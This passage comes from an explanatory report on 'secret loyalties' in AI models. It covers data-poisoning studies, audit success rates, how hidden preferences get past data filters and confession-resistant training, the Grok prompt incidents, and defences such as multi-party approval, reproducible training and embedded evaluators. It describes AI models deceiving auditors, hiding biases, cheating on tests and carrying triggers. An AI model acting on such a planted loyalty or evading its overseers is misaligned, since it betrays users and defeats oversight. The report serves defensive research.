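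Auditors can deal with this by repeating the test with other names. When Lamerton and Roger gave the middle-sized model prompts that described the loyalty in full, it revealed the loyalty in 18% of answers about the real principal and in 4% to 8% when they substituted other politicians. In principle, an auditor could try every plausible principal in every plausible situation. Testing 100 principals in 100 situations, with 20 conversations per pair, would take 200,000 conversations. A large AI company could perhaps afford this, but nobody can write a complete list of situations.

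The audits found so little partly because the loyalty was fragile. It worked about 70% of the time in the researchers' test conversations but less often in Petri's, even when Petri had exact instructions on what to look for. A loyalty that rarely activates is harder to find but also less useful to its principal. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could make the loyalty activate more reliably.

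### Knowing what to look for

Other audits have also depended heavily on hints. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), one team tampered with a model and another had to pick it out from a pair. One family of methods always identified the tampered image-recognition network when the auditors had hints. No method was effective on language models unless the auditors had some hint about the bad behaviour.

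The trading firm Jane Street publicly challenged people to find the hidden triggers in a group of language models. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, an account by participants, credits both a systematic search and trying words suggested by one creator's published interests, which included an anime series and research on sea slugs. Investigators who already suspect a particular employee could try words based on that person's interests, but most auditors would not know whose interests to study.

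In July 2026 the organisation Apart Research held a weekend contest on secret loyalties and gave participants models to audit. *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI* describes one participant's attempt on a 7-billion-parameter model. The model denied having any loyalty when asked. The participant then gave it business and legal scenarios that differed only in the company's name. It recommended strict scrutiny for one company, but for the other it made excuses for market dominance and suggested public-relations strategies. This was one person's weekend test of one model, but comparing names makes sense for secret loyalties in particular, because a loyal model must treat its principal differently from others at some point. The method depends on the auditor including the principal's name among those tested.

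### Looking inside the model

Lamerton and Roger used only black-box methods and suggested that white-box ones might work better. The largest comparison so far gives only limited support for this.

Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses per investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. This is a generous standard, because a real auditor would have to follow up all ten guesses.

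The table shows the overall success rates for some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Transcripts of earlier Petri audits | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Many conversations where the model writes the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose openings are already written | Black-box | 51.6% |
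| Adjusting internal activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a second AI model to write large batches of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the attempts where text continuation was available, the agent never used it.

Other white-box tools did better than the honesty adjustment. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger kind, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no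 tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

How well each tool worked depended on the hidden behaviour, as two examples show. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance, which led it to ask about policy, and it succeeded in eight attempts. It succeeded in 14 with a tool that describes internal activity in words, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this. But when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent was able to identify the behaviour in 14 or 15 of its attempts.

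White-box tools often produced evidence that the agent couldn't use. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competition problems. This was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general coding questions and missed the behaviour. The honesty adjustment, by contrast, made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

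These results look worse for white-box methods than those of Marks and colleagues, but the experiments differ in important ways. Marks's successful teams were people with access to the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and they think the gap between producing evidence and using it may narrow as agents improve. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) also got mixed results in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, which tested models that were keeping a secret. Black-box methods worked best in two settings and white-box methods in the third.

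White-box methods work much better when the auditor has a copy of the model known to be clean. Minder and colleagues had an AI agent compare a model's internal activity before and after further training. The agent identified the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

*LoyalLens*, a small 2026 project by 2vane, applied the same idea to secret loyalties. 2vane trained pairs of models on data that differed only in about 120 word fragments in the answers. One model in each pair learned to favour a fictional principal and the other stayed neutral. A probe separated their internal activity perfectly, even on prompts unrelated to the principal.

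2vane contrasts this with Lamerton and Roger's 0% detection rate and attributes the difference to white-box access. The comparison is unfair because the two projects used different loyalties, and Lamerton and Roger's auditors had no matching clean model to train a probe on. Someone who buys a finished model normally doesn't have one either. A probe trained for one principal also failed for another. 2vane's project does show that a loyalty can leave traces in a model's activity even when the conversation is unrelated to it.

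2vane also varied how much the principal stood to gain from the models' decisions, to test what kind of loyalty they had. The models favoured the principal, but no more strongly when it had more to gain. They seem to have acquired a general bias towards the principal rather than a goal of advancing its interests.

### Screening the training data

A developer can also look for poisoned examples before training a model. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions. They randomly sampled 100 conversations from each mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each from 1 to 5 on how concerning it was as training data. The table shows how many conversations received a 5.

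| Poisoned share of the data | Rated 5, out of 100 | Actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The models from all three dilutions still acted on the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the conversations meant to activate it. The fixed-prompt audits caught these models even less often than they caught the main models.

The share of alarms that were correct fell from 71% to 33%, but the screening model may have been no worse at telling poisoned conversations from clean ones. Each sample had two false alarms, and only the number of poisoned conversations fell. At the same rates, a million conversations with 250 poisoned ones would produce about 20,000 false alarms and perhaps 100 real finds, though this estimate is rough because the three samples were so small. The screening also missed many poisoned conversations. About 12 of the first 100 conversations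 should have been poisoned, and only five of those 12 got the top rating.

Lamerton and Roger argue that one correct alarm is enough to start an investigation. This is reasonable for their data, in which an assistant encouraged people to commit extreme acts for a named politician, because a person who read one of those conversations would see the problem immediately.

### Poisoned data that looks clean

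Training data can also change a model's behaviour without containing anything suspicious. In one experiment that Banerjee describes, a model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers. A second model trained on these numbers developed the same preference, but only if both had started from the same base model. In another, researchers trained a model to behave like the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the evil Terminator's goals. No training example paired that year with that behaviour, so a filter could not have found the trigger in the data.

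*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that a preference can pass between unrelated models through ordinary-looking text. A model with a hidden liking for Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom answered everyday questions, and the researchers removed every answer in which they could detect the preference. The remaining answers included a temperature conversion and a sentence rewritten in another grammatical form. Models from other companies still picked up the preference when they trained on these answers.

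To measure this, the researchers asked each trained model 50 variations on "name your favourite" and counted how often it named the target. The next table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The first column is a baseline, for which the researchers removed a random tenth of the data. For the second, an AI judge that knew the target and the method removed whatever it found suspicious. For the third, another model reworded every answer.

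| Target | Random removal | Informed judge | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Models trained on clean data almost never named the target. The informed judge flagged 1% to 6% of the poisoned examples and a similar share of the clean ones. The same kind of judge had caught every poisoned example from several older, cruder attacks.

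Draganov and colleagues report that the attack survived 11 defences, but that count includes the random removal, so there were ten actual defences. They describe the effect of rewording as marginal, which slightly understates it, since rewording cut the Reagan preference from 78% to 24% on a smaller version of GPT-4.1. A classifier trained on actual poisoned examples, which no real defender would have, eliminated the Stalin preference in that model but not the other three.

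The finished models were easier to detect than the data. In tests using direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", an AI judge flagged a model with the ordinary Reagan preference as suspicious every time, and a clean model 30% of the time. This fits Banerjee's view that a consistent bias is relatively easy to find by asking repeatedly. The researchers then made a version that favoured Catholicism mainly when the user mentioned Reagan, and audits of that model were much less successful.

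Draganov and colleagues counted the models' stated favourites but did not test whether a model would act on behalf of Reagan or the United Kingdom, so the results do not establish a secret loyalty. The attack also required much more control over the training data than inserting 250 documents does. In the main experiments every training example was poisoned, and in mixed data the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. An insider who supplies a whole post-training dataset could have that much control, but someone posting text on the public web could not. The researchers did not test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern that the automated defences had missed.

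### Grok

No one has publicly shown that a released model has a secret loyalty trained into its weights. The closest cases involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

The first two incidents involved Grok's system prompt, the written instructions that a company places before each conversation. In February 2025 users found an instruction in the prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. In May 2025 Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including some about baseball. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation and bypassed its review process. The company promised stricter checks and began publishing the prompt.

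If xAI's accounts are right, a trusted contributor got a change past review both times, much as in the older software cases. The February change also favoured a particular person, and users weren't told. But both changes were made to text that anyone with access could read and delete, and left the model's weights unchanged. Users also noticed them quickly. In February they got Grok to show its instructions, and in May the behaviour appeared in so many conversations that it was hard to miss.

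The third case is harder to interpret. In July 2025, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on divisive subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. This is the deployed model mentioned in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. xAI said it had not intended the behavior. By its account, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but it knew that xAI had built it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI then changed the model's instructions to discourage these searches.

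The explanation is plausible because the searches were visible to users, and someone planting a secret loyalty would presumably have tried to hide them. But outsiders had no access to the training data, so they could not check whether anything in it had encouraged the habit. Someone who had planted a loyalty could also have given the same explanation, which is the same problem that deniable backdoors pose.

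### Text left on the public web

Several reports claim that public text has poisoned released models, with evidence of varying strength. Two concern Pliny the Liberator, a security researcher who publishes jailbreaks, prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules. According to Banerjee, typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove Grok 4's safeguards, because the model had trained on posts from the social network X that were full of Pliny's jailbreaks. Banerjee regards this as an accident, which would mean that a working trigger can end up in a commercial model without anyone planting it.

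The second report describes a deliberate attack. Banerjee and Aarne state that in 2025 Pliny backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, by placing text in public code repositories that its developers then used for training. They cite an article that Pliny co-wrote. But in his own essay on the subject, Banerjee writes that he knows of no evidence that Pliny has been secretly poisoning public repositories. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Only DeepSeek could settle the matter, by retraining the model without those repositories and checking whether the jailbreak still worked.

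The most widely cited example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 Russian websites that has published millions of articles, apparently aimed at the programs that collect text for AI companies. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, warned that chatbots were repeating the network's claims, but it did not release its prompts, so nobody could repeat its test exactly. A later preliminary study found disinformation in only 5% of chatbot answers. The few references to Pravda sites appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions on which little reliable information existed.

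According to that study, the chatbots were probably citing these sites because they had found nothing better, not because anyone had manipulated their training. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat an article it never trained on. Banerjee found no good evidence that the network's articles had entered training data and changed a model's behaviour.

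## Which software and hardware defences work for AI training

Auditors often failed to find hidden behaviour in finished models, and filters let poisoned training data through. A company would do better to stop people from planting a loyalty in a model, or at least to keep enough evidence to identify who did it. Software and chip engineers have six defences that might help.

### Approval by several people

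The simplest defence against a lone insider is to require a second person to approve a change before it takes effect. This would probably have stopped the SushiSwap contractor, who acted alone in redirecting the exchange's funds.

A GitHub rule requiring a second maintainer to approve every change might not have stopped Jia Tan. Lasse Collin, the other maintainer of XZ Utils, would probably have approved the test files that hid the malicious code, because they looked like the project's other samples. The altered build script never entered the repository, so the rule would not have covered it.

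Honest reviewers did approve other changes by Jia Tan. Lins and colleagues describe a November 2021 change to another project, libarchive, that replaced a function called safe_fprintf with a less secure one. The reviewers accepted it without noticing anything suspicious, though nobody knows whether it was part of the plan.

A rule requiring Collin to build each release archive himself and compare it with Jia Tan's would have worked better, because the altered script would have shown up as a difference. But an attacker who needs a second approver can create a fake one, and this attack probably already involved several fake accounts. Lins and colleagues suggest checking people's legal identity before making them maintainers. Debian's package maintainers already meet newcomers in person and check their identity documents. A well-funded attacker could still steal an identity or bribe an honest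 maintainer, and some developers of privacy software have good reasons to stay anonymous.

AI companies know who their employees are, so fake colleagues are less of a problem. An early Anthropic post, *Frontier Model Security*, called for "two-party control" of every system used to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced models, comparing it to a vault that opens only when two people use two keys. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve any model release and any change to the training data or the programs that filter it. They also want someone independent to check, before each release, that the model is the one the company approved.

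Companies have some controls like these, but outsiders can't see how strict they are. xAI said that somebody bypassed its review process for Grok's system prompt in May 2025. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims to make its systems much harder to tamper with by July 2027. It leaves some details of its protections out of the public version to avoid helping attackers.

Approval works less well for data than for code, because a reviewer can read a twenty-line patch but not a large dataset. Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 training conversations to instil a narrow loyalty in a model. At one a minute, reading them would take 1,000 hours, so an approver would have to rely on samples and filters. To make the filters harder for an insider to evade, Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the filtering among teams so that few people understand all of it. They concede that this slows the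 work and gives those few people more power.

They also suggest planting known bad examples to check that the filters still catch them. A company could test its human approvers in the same way. Unlike the Linux developers in the Minnesota study, employees could agree in advance to occasional tests without knowing when one would come.

These defences do little about senior people. Banerjee and Aarne note that executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* recommends strict access rules that apply to executives too, but the executives' own subordinates would still have to enforce them.

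### Builds that anyone can repeat

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source gets the same file, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often aren't, because the tools add details such as the time or adapt the program to the machine that builds it. Once engineers have removed these differences, two people can build the program independently and compare hashes, which are short values computed from a file that change if any part of it changes.

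A provenance record is a tamper-evident record of what went into a product, who put it there and when. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, records in SLSA's format list the system that built the program, the instructions and settings it used, and the hash of every dependency. Sigstore, a related system, ties each signature to a person's online identity and enters it in a public log, so developers can see if someone else has signed something in their name.

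A reproducible build would have exposed the SolarWinds attack. The intruders changed the source only while the company's machines were building Orion, so a build from the repository on another machine would have produced a different file. Checking the signature didn't help customers, because SolarWinds had signed the backdoored version.

XZ Utils is a harder test for the defence of repeating a build and comparing the results. The malicious code was in both the repository and the release archive, but the script that unpacked it was only in the archive. Whether the comparison reveals the backdoor therefore depends on whether people repeat the build from the repository or from the archive.

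| What someone repeats | What they find |
|---|---|
| Building the package from Jia Tan's archive | The builds match, and all contain the backdoor |
| Building the package from the repository | No working backdoor, because nothing unpacks the test files |
| Making the archive from the repository | A different build script from the one in Jia Tan's archive |

Lins and colleagues recommend having an automated system make the archive by following instructions kept in the repository. In 2024, Linux distributions were far from being able to check this. Lins and colleagues couldn't even identify where the code had come from for nine of the roughly 61 Debian packages they examined.

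Jia Tan could also have adapted to this defence by putting the altered script in the repository. Every build would then have matched again, and all of them would have contained the backdoor. But the script would have been in the project's public history, where a reviewer would have had a better chance of noticing it.

### Repeating or recording a training run

The AI counterpart of a reproducible build is to retrain a model with the same data and code, then compare the weights. Retraining takes as much computation as the original training and usually gives slightly different weights, because rounding errors depend on the order in which numbers are added. For example, a computer that keeps only four digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds that to 1,001. Training adds huge quantities of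 numbers on many chips at once, and the order can vary from run to run. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so tiny differences can grow.

Two training runs can therefore end with different hashes even if nobody tampered with either. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out tampering. They call for research on deterministic training, which would give identical results every time, and cite Yonadav Shavit's work on verifying training runs as a promising start. Until then, an auditor would have to tolerate small differences, and an attacker could try to hide changes among them.

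An auditor may be able to check a training run by repeating only part of it. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment in training. The auditor could start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next and compare the result with the saved copy. Suppose a run has 1,000 such stretches and an insider has tampered with ten. Repeating 50 at random would take about 5% of the original run's computation and have a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the insider tampered with only one stretch, the chance falls to 5%. Post-training is usually much shorter than pre-training, so a company might be able to repeat all of it.

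Detailed records also take a lot of storage. For every training step, Banerjee and Aarne would ideally store some or all of the weights before and after, the adjustments made, the settings, the random seeds and the data used. One copy of a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Saving a copy at each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes for the weights alone. A smaller record could keep the data, code and seeds, but only a hash of most checkpoints.

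Repeating the training run and getting the same weights would show that they came from the recorded data and code. This check would expose someone who had swapped in weights trained elsewhere or secretly added unrecorded data. But if the recorded data is poisoned, repeating the run will train the same loyalty again, much as rebuilding XZ Utils from the poisoned archive reproduced the backdoor.

The records would still help investigators. Once they knew what the model did wrong, they could search the data for the examples responsible and see who had added them. Banerjee and Aarne expect this to be easier than filtering out every kind of poison in advance.

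Developers can also sign a model by calculating a hash of the finished weights and signing it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check whether the weights have changed. In *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a signature check for robot software with 5,000 simulated attacks. The check rejected every package that was altered, forged or signed by an untrusted publisher. But it isn't designed to stop an insider who signs malicious code with a valid key. Requiring several signatures would protect against one such insider, but not against all the signers acting together.

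Companies have made more progress on protecting finished models than on verifying training. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its live systems come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all the text that its models process internally, which has caught one rare and harmless fault. It also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI models. Banerjee and Aarne say verification during training still needs more research.

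### A clean copy to compare with

A trusted reference is a copy or design known to be clean. Comparing code or designs with one exposed the 2003 change to Linux and most of the altered chip designs, because any difference from the reference was suspicious.

A finished AI model has a similar reference, the checkpoint that the company approved for release. Banerjee and Aarne suggest regularly checking that the weights on the company's servers have the same hash as this checkpoint, ideally through a channel protected by hardware. This would catch someone who swapped the weights after approval.

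A newly trained model has no reference to check it against, because nobody can write down in advance which weights a training run should produce. By contrast, a chip's design file specifies where every part should go, and Wheeler's double-compiling test works because a compiler's source code determines what the compiler should produce.

Earlier checkpoints can partly fill this gap. If someone crudely tampers with the weights, for example by adding random noise, the model's prediction errors suddenly increase. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this stands out because developers routinely record those errors at each checkpoint. A planted loyalty could be much harder to see, since Lamerton and Roger's training hardly changed their models' everyday answers.

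An auditor can also compare a model's internal activity before and after post-training, which worked well in the earlier experiments. But post-training deliberately changes many things in a commercial model, and a planted loyalty would be just one more change. A company that suspected one supplier could train two copies, one with that supplier's data and one without, and compare them, which would leave fewer innocent differences to sort through.

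Checkpoints are probably most useful after someone has discovered bad behaviour. An investigator with 1,000 saved checkpoints could test the middle one, then the middle of the half in which the behaviour first appeared, and so on. About ten tests would identify the stretch of training responsible, and the investigator could then search the data from that stretch. This works only if the investigator can trigger the behaviour and the model kept it after learning it.

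The earliest checkpoint may not be clean either, because poisoned pre-training data could affect the model from very early on. Companies also train new models on text written by older ones, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a loyalty to its successor this way.

### Reasons for unexplained choices

A rule requiring a checkable explanation for every constant would have forced the NSA to generate Dual_EC's Q openly and prevented years of suspicion about the NIST curves.

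Lins and colleagues recommend that projects store the commands that generate their test files instead of the files themselves, and create the files when the tests run. This might have made the attack harder for Jia Tan, who said that the first poisoned files came from random data. Nobody could check this claim by generating the files again.

The closest match to Q in AI training is the random numbers that determine a model's starting weights. Rigging such numbers was enough to plant the backdoor in Goldwasser and colleagues' cosine network. A company could rule this out fairly easily by calculating its random numbers from something it doesn't control, such as share prices on a date agreed in advance.

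Developers also need to account for their data, and there is far more of it. Banerjee and Aarne propose recording the web address and date of each piece of web text, the model that wrote each synthetic example, and every change to the data. They would examine purchased data especially carefully, but they think suppliers still need better ways to prove that nobody has tampered with it.

Companies can also publish the principles they train a model to follow. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" describing how its model Claude should behave, and promises to update the public version within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a newer one. The public version may therefore be out of date for up to three months. Publication makes it harder to hide a loyalty in the constitution itself, but somebody could still put one in the training data.

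For a while, Anthropic also routinely checked a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards against the constitution. It stopped because the checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed, and a recent repeat again found nothing. This is mildly reassuring, but sampling is a poor way to find something rare. If 250 of a million examples were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them 78% of the time. Even if the sample included one, a reviewer might not recognise it.

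Explanations for design choices are also weaker evidence in AI than in cryptography. Anyone can verify in seconds that a cryptographic constant comes from a published phrase. In AI training, the honest reason for many choices is that they worked better in a test. Someone planting a loyalty could give the same reason, and it might be true, because a dataset can both improve a model's coding and make it disloyal. Each of Juniper's suspicious changes in 2008 also had a plausible ordinary reason.

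### Outsiders with the whole product

Andres Freund didn't need anyone's permission to investigate XZ Utils, and neither did the researchers who analysed Juniper's firmware. Outsiders can examine some AI models similarly because their developers publish the weights, though often not the training data. The leading closed models run only on servers their developers control. Customers can send messages and read the replies, but Lamerton and Roger's audits found very little with this kind of access.

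Outsiders who want to see more need an agreement with the company. In February and March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that all four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

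In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), the research organisation Apollo Research calls for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It argues that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, isn't enough, because a model might do harm inside the company long before then, for example by poisoning its successor. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to problems.

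Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team such access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto the team's published conclusions, although it can require the team to remove some sensitive details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that outsiders need this access because the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

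OpenAI followed in November with more limited arrangements, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the groups' reports and ask them to delay publication. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

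Evaluators inside a company could look for a secret loyalty in places customers never see. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about those models and talk to employees. Access to training data mattered a great deal in the hidden-objective experiment.

The OpenAI pilots have other priorities. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concentrates on whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's team will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Either team might come across a planted loyalty, but a proper search would also need the training data and a record of who changed it.

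Some critics doubt that these evaluators are independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

The objection matters most if the company itself plants the backdoor, because the company decides which evaluators to admit and what they see. Apollo has negotiated the right to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, which should at least make it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow inspection as a complete one. Anthropic acknowledges that there are still no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, and no settled way to pay evaluators.

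Evaluators also need to know that they are examining the model the public uses. The lottery association's auditors approved one file while the machines ran another. Evaluators could detect a similar swap with a signed checkpoint and regular checks of the servers.

### Models from other companies

Wheeler's test used a second compiler from a different origin to check a suspect one. AI users can do something similar by having one company's model check another's work. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the US government buy models from all three of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so that employees can use each to check the others. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also recommends buying from several companies, and using evaluation tools from a different source than the model they evaluate.

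Researchers already use one company's model to check the training of another's on a small scale. Lamerton and Roger used one of Anthropic's models to screen the data for a loyalty they were planting in a Chinese model. None of the goals in Anthropic's public roadmap involves checks by another company's models. Anthropic plans to use AI to search its records for misconduct by people and AI models, and a secretly loyal model would be unsuitable for that work.

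Comparing AI models is less conclusive than comparing compilers. In Wheeler's test, the final file should match the suspect compiler exactly, so a single different bit is a warning. Two AI models without backdoors often answer the same question differently, so a disagreement is only a reason to look more closely. Two models can also make the same mistake. Changing only the names in a question, as in the earlier audits, may help if only one model treats a particular name differently.

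The models also have to be independent, and in practice they may share a good deal:

- **Public text:** Companies collect data from many of the same websites, so one poisoned page could end up in several models.
- **Suppliers:** If two companies buy examples or human ratings from the same contractor, an insider there could reach both.
- **Artificial data:** Draganov and colleagues found that a hidden preference can pass between models from different companies through ordinary-looking text.
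- **Insiders:** A state could recruit employees at more than one company.

Even a little overlap in suppliers can undo most of the benefit of using two models. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of being secretly loyal to the same government. If these risks are independent, the chance that both are loyal is 0.25%. If half of each model's risk comes from a shared supplier that would compromise both, the chance rises to just over 2.5%, about ten times as high. Two models loyal to rival governments would be less of a problem, because each might expose the other.

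Companies rarely publish enough about their data and suppliers for a customer to work out how much their models have in common. A government could ask for this information before buying a model.

### The six defences compared

The table shows how each defence relates to earlier cases and how far AI developers had got with it by December 2026.

| Defence | Earlier case | Counterpart in AI training | Known use in AI | Main weakness |
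|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people | Would probably have stopped the SushiSwap contractor, but perhaps not Jia Tan | Approval of data changes, filters and releases | Some review rules, with few public details | Reviewers can't read all the data, and executives can override them |
| Repeatable builds and records | Would have exposed SolarWinds, and XZ Utils if people had also checked the archive | Repeating parts of training, logging it and signing weights | Prototype checks on live models, with central records planned | Repeating a run on poisoned data reproduces the loyalty |
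| Trusted reference | Exposed the 2003 Linux change and most of the altered chip designs | Approved weights for a finished model, earlier checkpoints for a new one | Developers routinely save checkpoints | No clean reference for newly trained weights |
| Documented reasons | Would have prevented the suspected backdoor in Dual_EC | Recorded origins for data, random numbers and rules | A published constitution at Anthropic | "It worked better" is often the only reason |
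| Outside inspection | Exposed XZ Utils and explained the ScreenOS backdoor | Evaluators inside the company | METR at Anthropic, four groups at OpenAI | The company controls access |
| Independent second system | Can expose a corrupted compiler | Checks by other companies' models | Small experiments | Shared data or suppliers, and honest disagreements |

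## Where the comparison with AI models fails

The six defences come from fields where a hidden function normally stays as its planter made it. A loyalty trained into a model may cause behaviour nobody planned, spread further than intended, fade with later training or pass to another model. Some of these differences help the planter and others help the defender.

### A goal in place of a payload

The vsFTPd backdoor did the same thing every time someone typed a smiley face. Many methods for finding backdoors in AI models rely on this kind of fixed link between an input and an act. One of them, Neural Cleanse, finds the smallest change to an input that would push a classifier towards each possible answer. A backdoor acts as a shortcut to one answer, so that answer needs an unusually small change. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a post by Joe Kwon, points out that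 a model which decides for itself when to help its principal may have no such shortcut, because no particular input leads to a particular act. Such a model might recommend the principal's software to one customer, play down a scandal for another, and do nothing for a third who seems likely to check. An auditor who found one of these acts could not infer the others from it.

This helps the planter, but it also gives the defender something to look for. A broadly loyal model has to distinguish its principal from everyone else and have some idea of what the principal wants, whereas a program can check a password without containing any information about who benefits. Kwon suggests searching a model's internal activity for signs that it gives one person or organisation special treatment, or that it considered acting and decided against it. Such signs could appear even in conversations where the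 model did nothing wrong. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026), Kwon and colleagues warn that auditors may struggle to distinguish loyalty to someone from ordinary knowledge about them. They also expect a narrow loyalty with a simple trigger to leave fainter traces.

Someone who plants a goal in an AI model also gives up some control, because they depend on the model's judgement. Whoever held the key to the XZ Utils backdoor could have decided what to run on each server. With a planted goal, a single clumsy attempt by the model to help the planter could expose the goal if the wrong user saw it. Researchers have so far built only narrow loyalties, and the agenda leaves open whether current methods can produce broad ones.

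### The dispute over difficulty

Kwon also argued that a loyalty would probably take much more training data than a simple backdoor, which would give filters a better chance of catching it. A commenter strongly disagreed, pointing out that a large model has already learned what the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a secret agent behaves. Someone could tell the model that it was loyal to the party and that any unexpected mention of bluebells was a signal to act. Training would only have to connect a cue to a role the model had already learned. The commenter cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model to answer as Adolf Hitler when asked for a certain format. The training data contained harmless biographical details but never his name.

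Kwon agreed that the model would already have the knowledge, but argued that it is harder to make a model keep pursuing a goal in new situations than to make it play a part, because a model imitating Hitler on request doesn't have to weigh risks or plan ahead. The reader replied that models are trained on many examples of people with a hidden agenda, such as advertisers and propagandists, so this behaviour should be easy for them too. Both thought the question needed experiments.

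The experiments so far don't settle the question. Lamerton and Roger needed far more examples to plant a narrow loyalty than a fixed phrase, which seems to support Kwon. But two of the three kinds of conversation in their data taught the model when not to act, so part of the data was used to keep the loyalty narrow. Their largest model also had only 32 billion parameters, and the reader's argument is strongest for models with extensive knowledge.

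An insider with enough access might avoid the problem. Kwon notes that developers already use written principles, such as a constitution, to instil broad dispositions. An insider who secretly altered those principles could use the company's own training process to instil a goal.

### Training that spreads or fails to take

A programmer can read a backdoor's code to work out what it will do, but someone who plants a loyalty in an AI model through training has no equivalent text to read.

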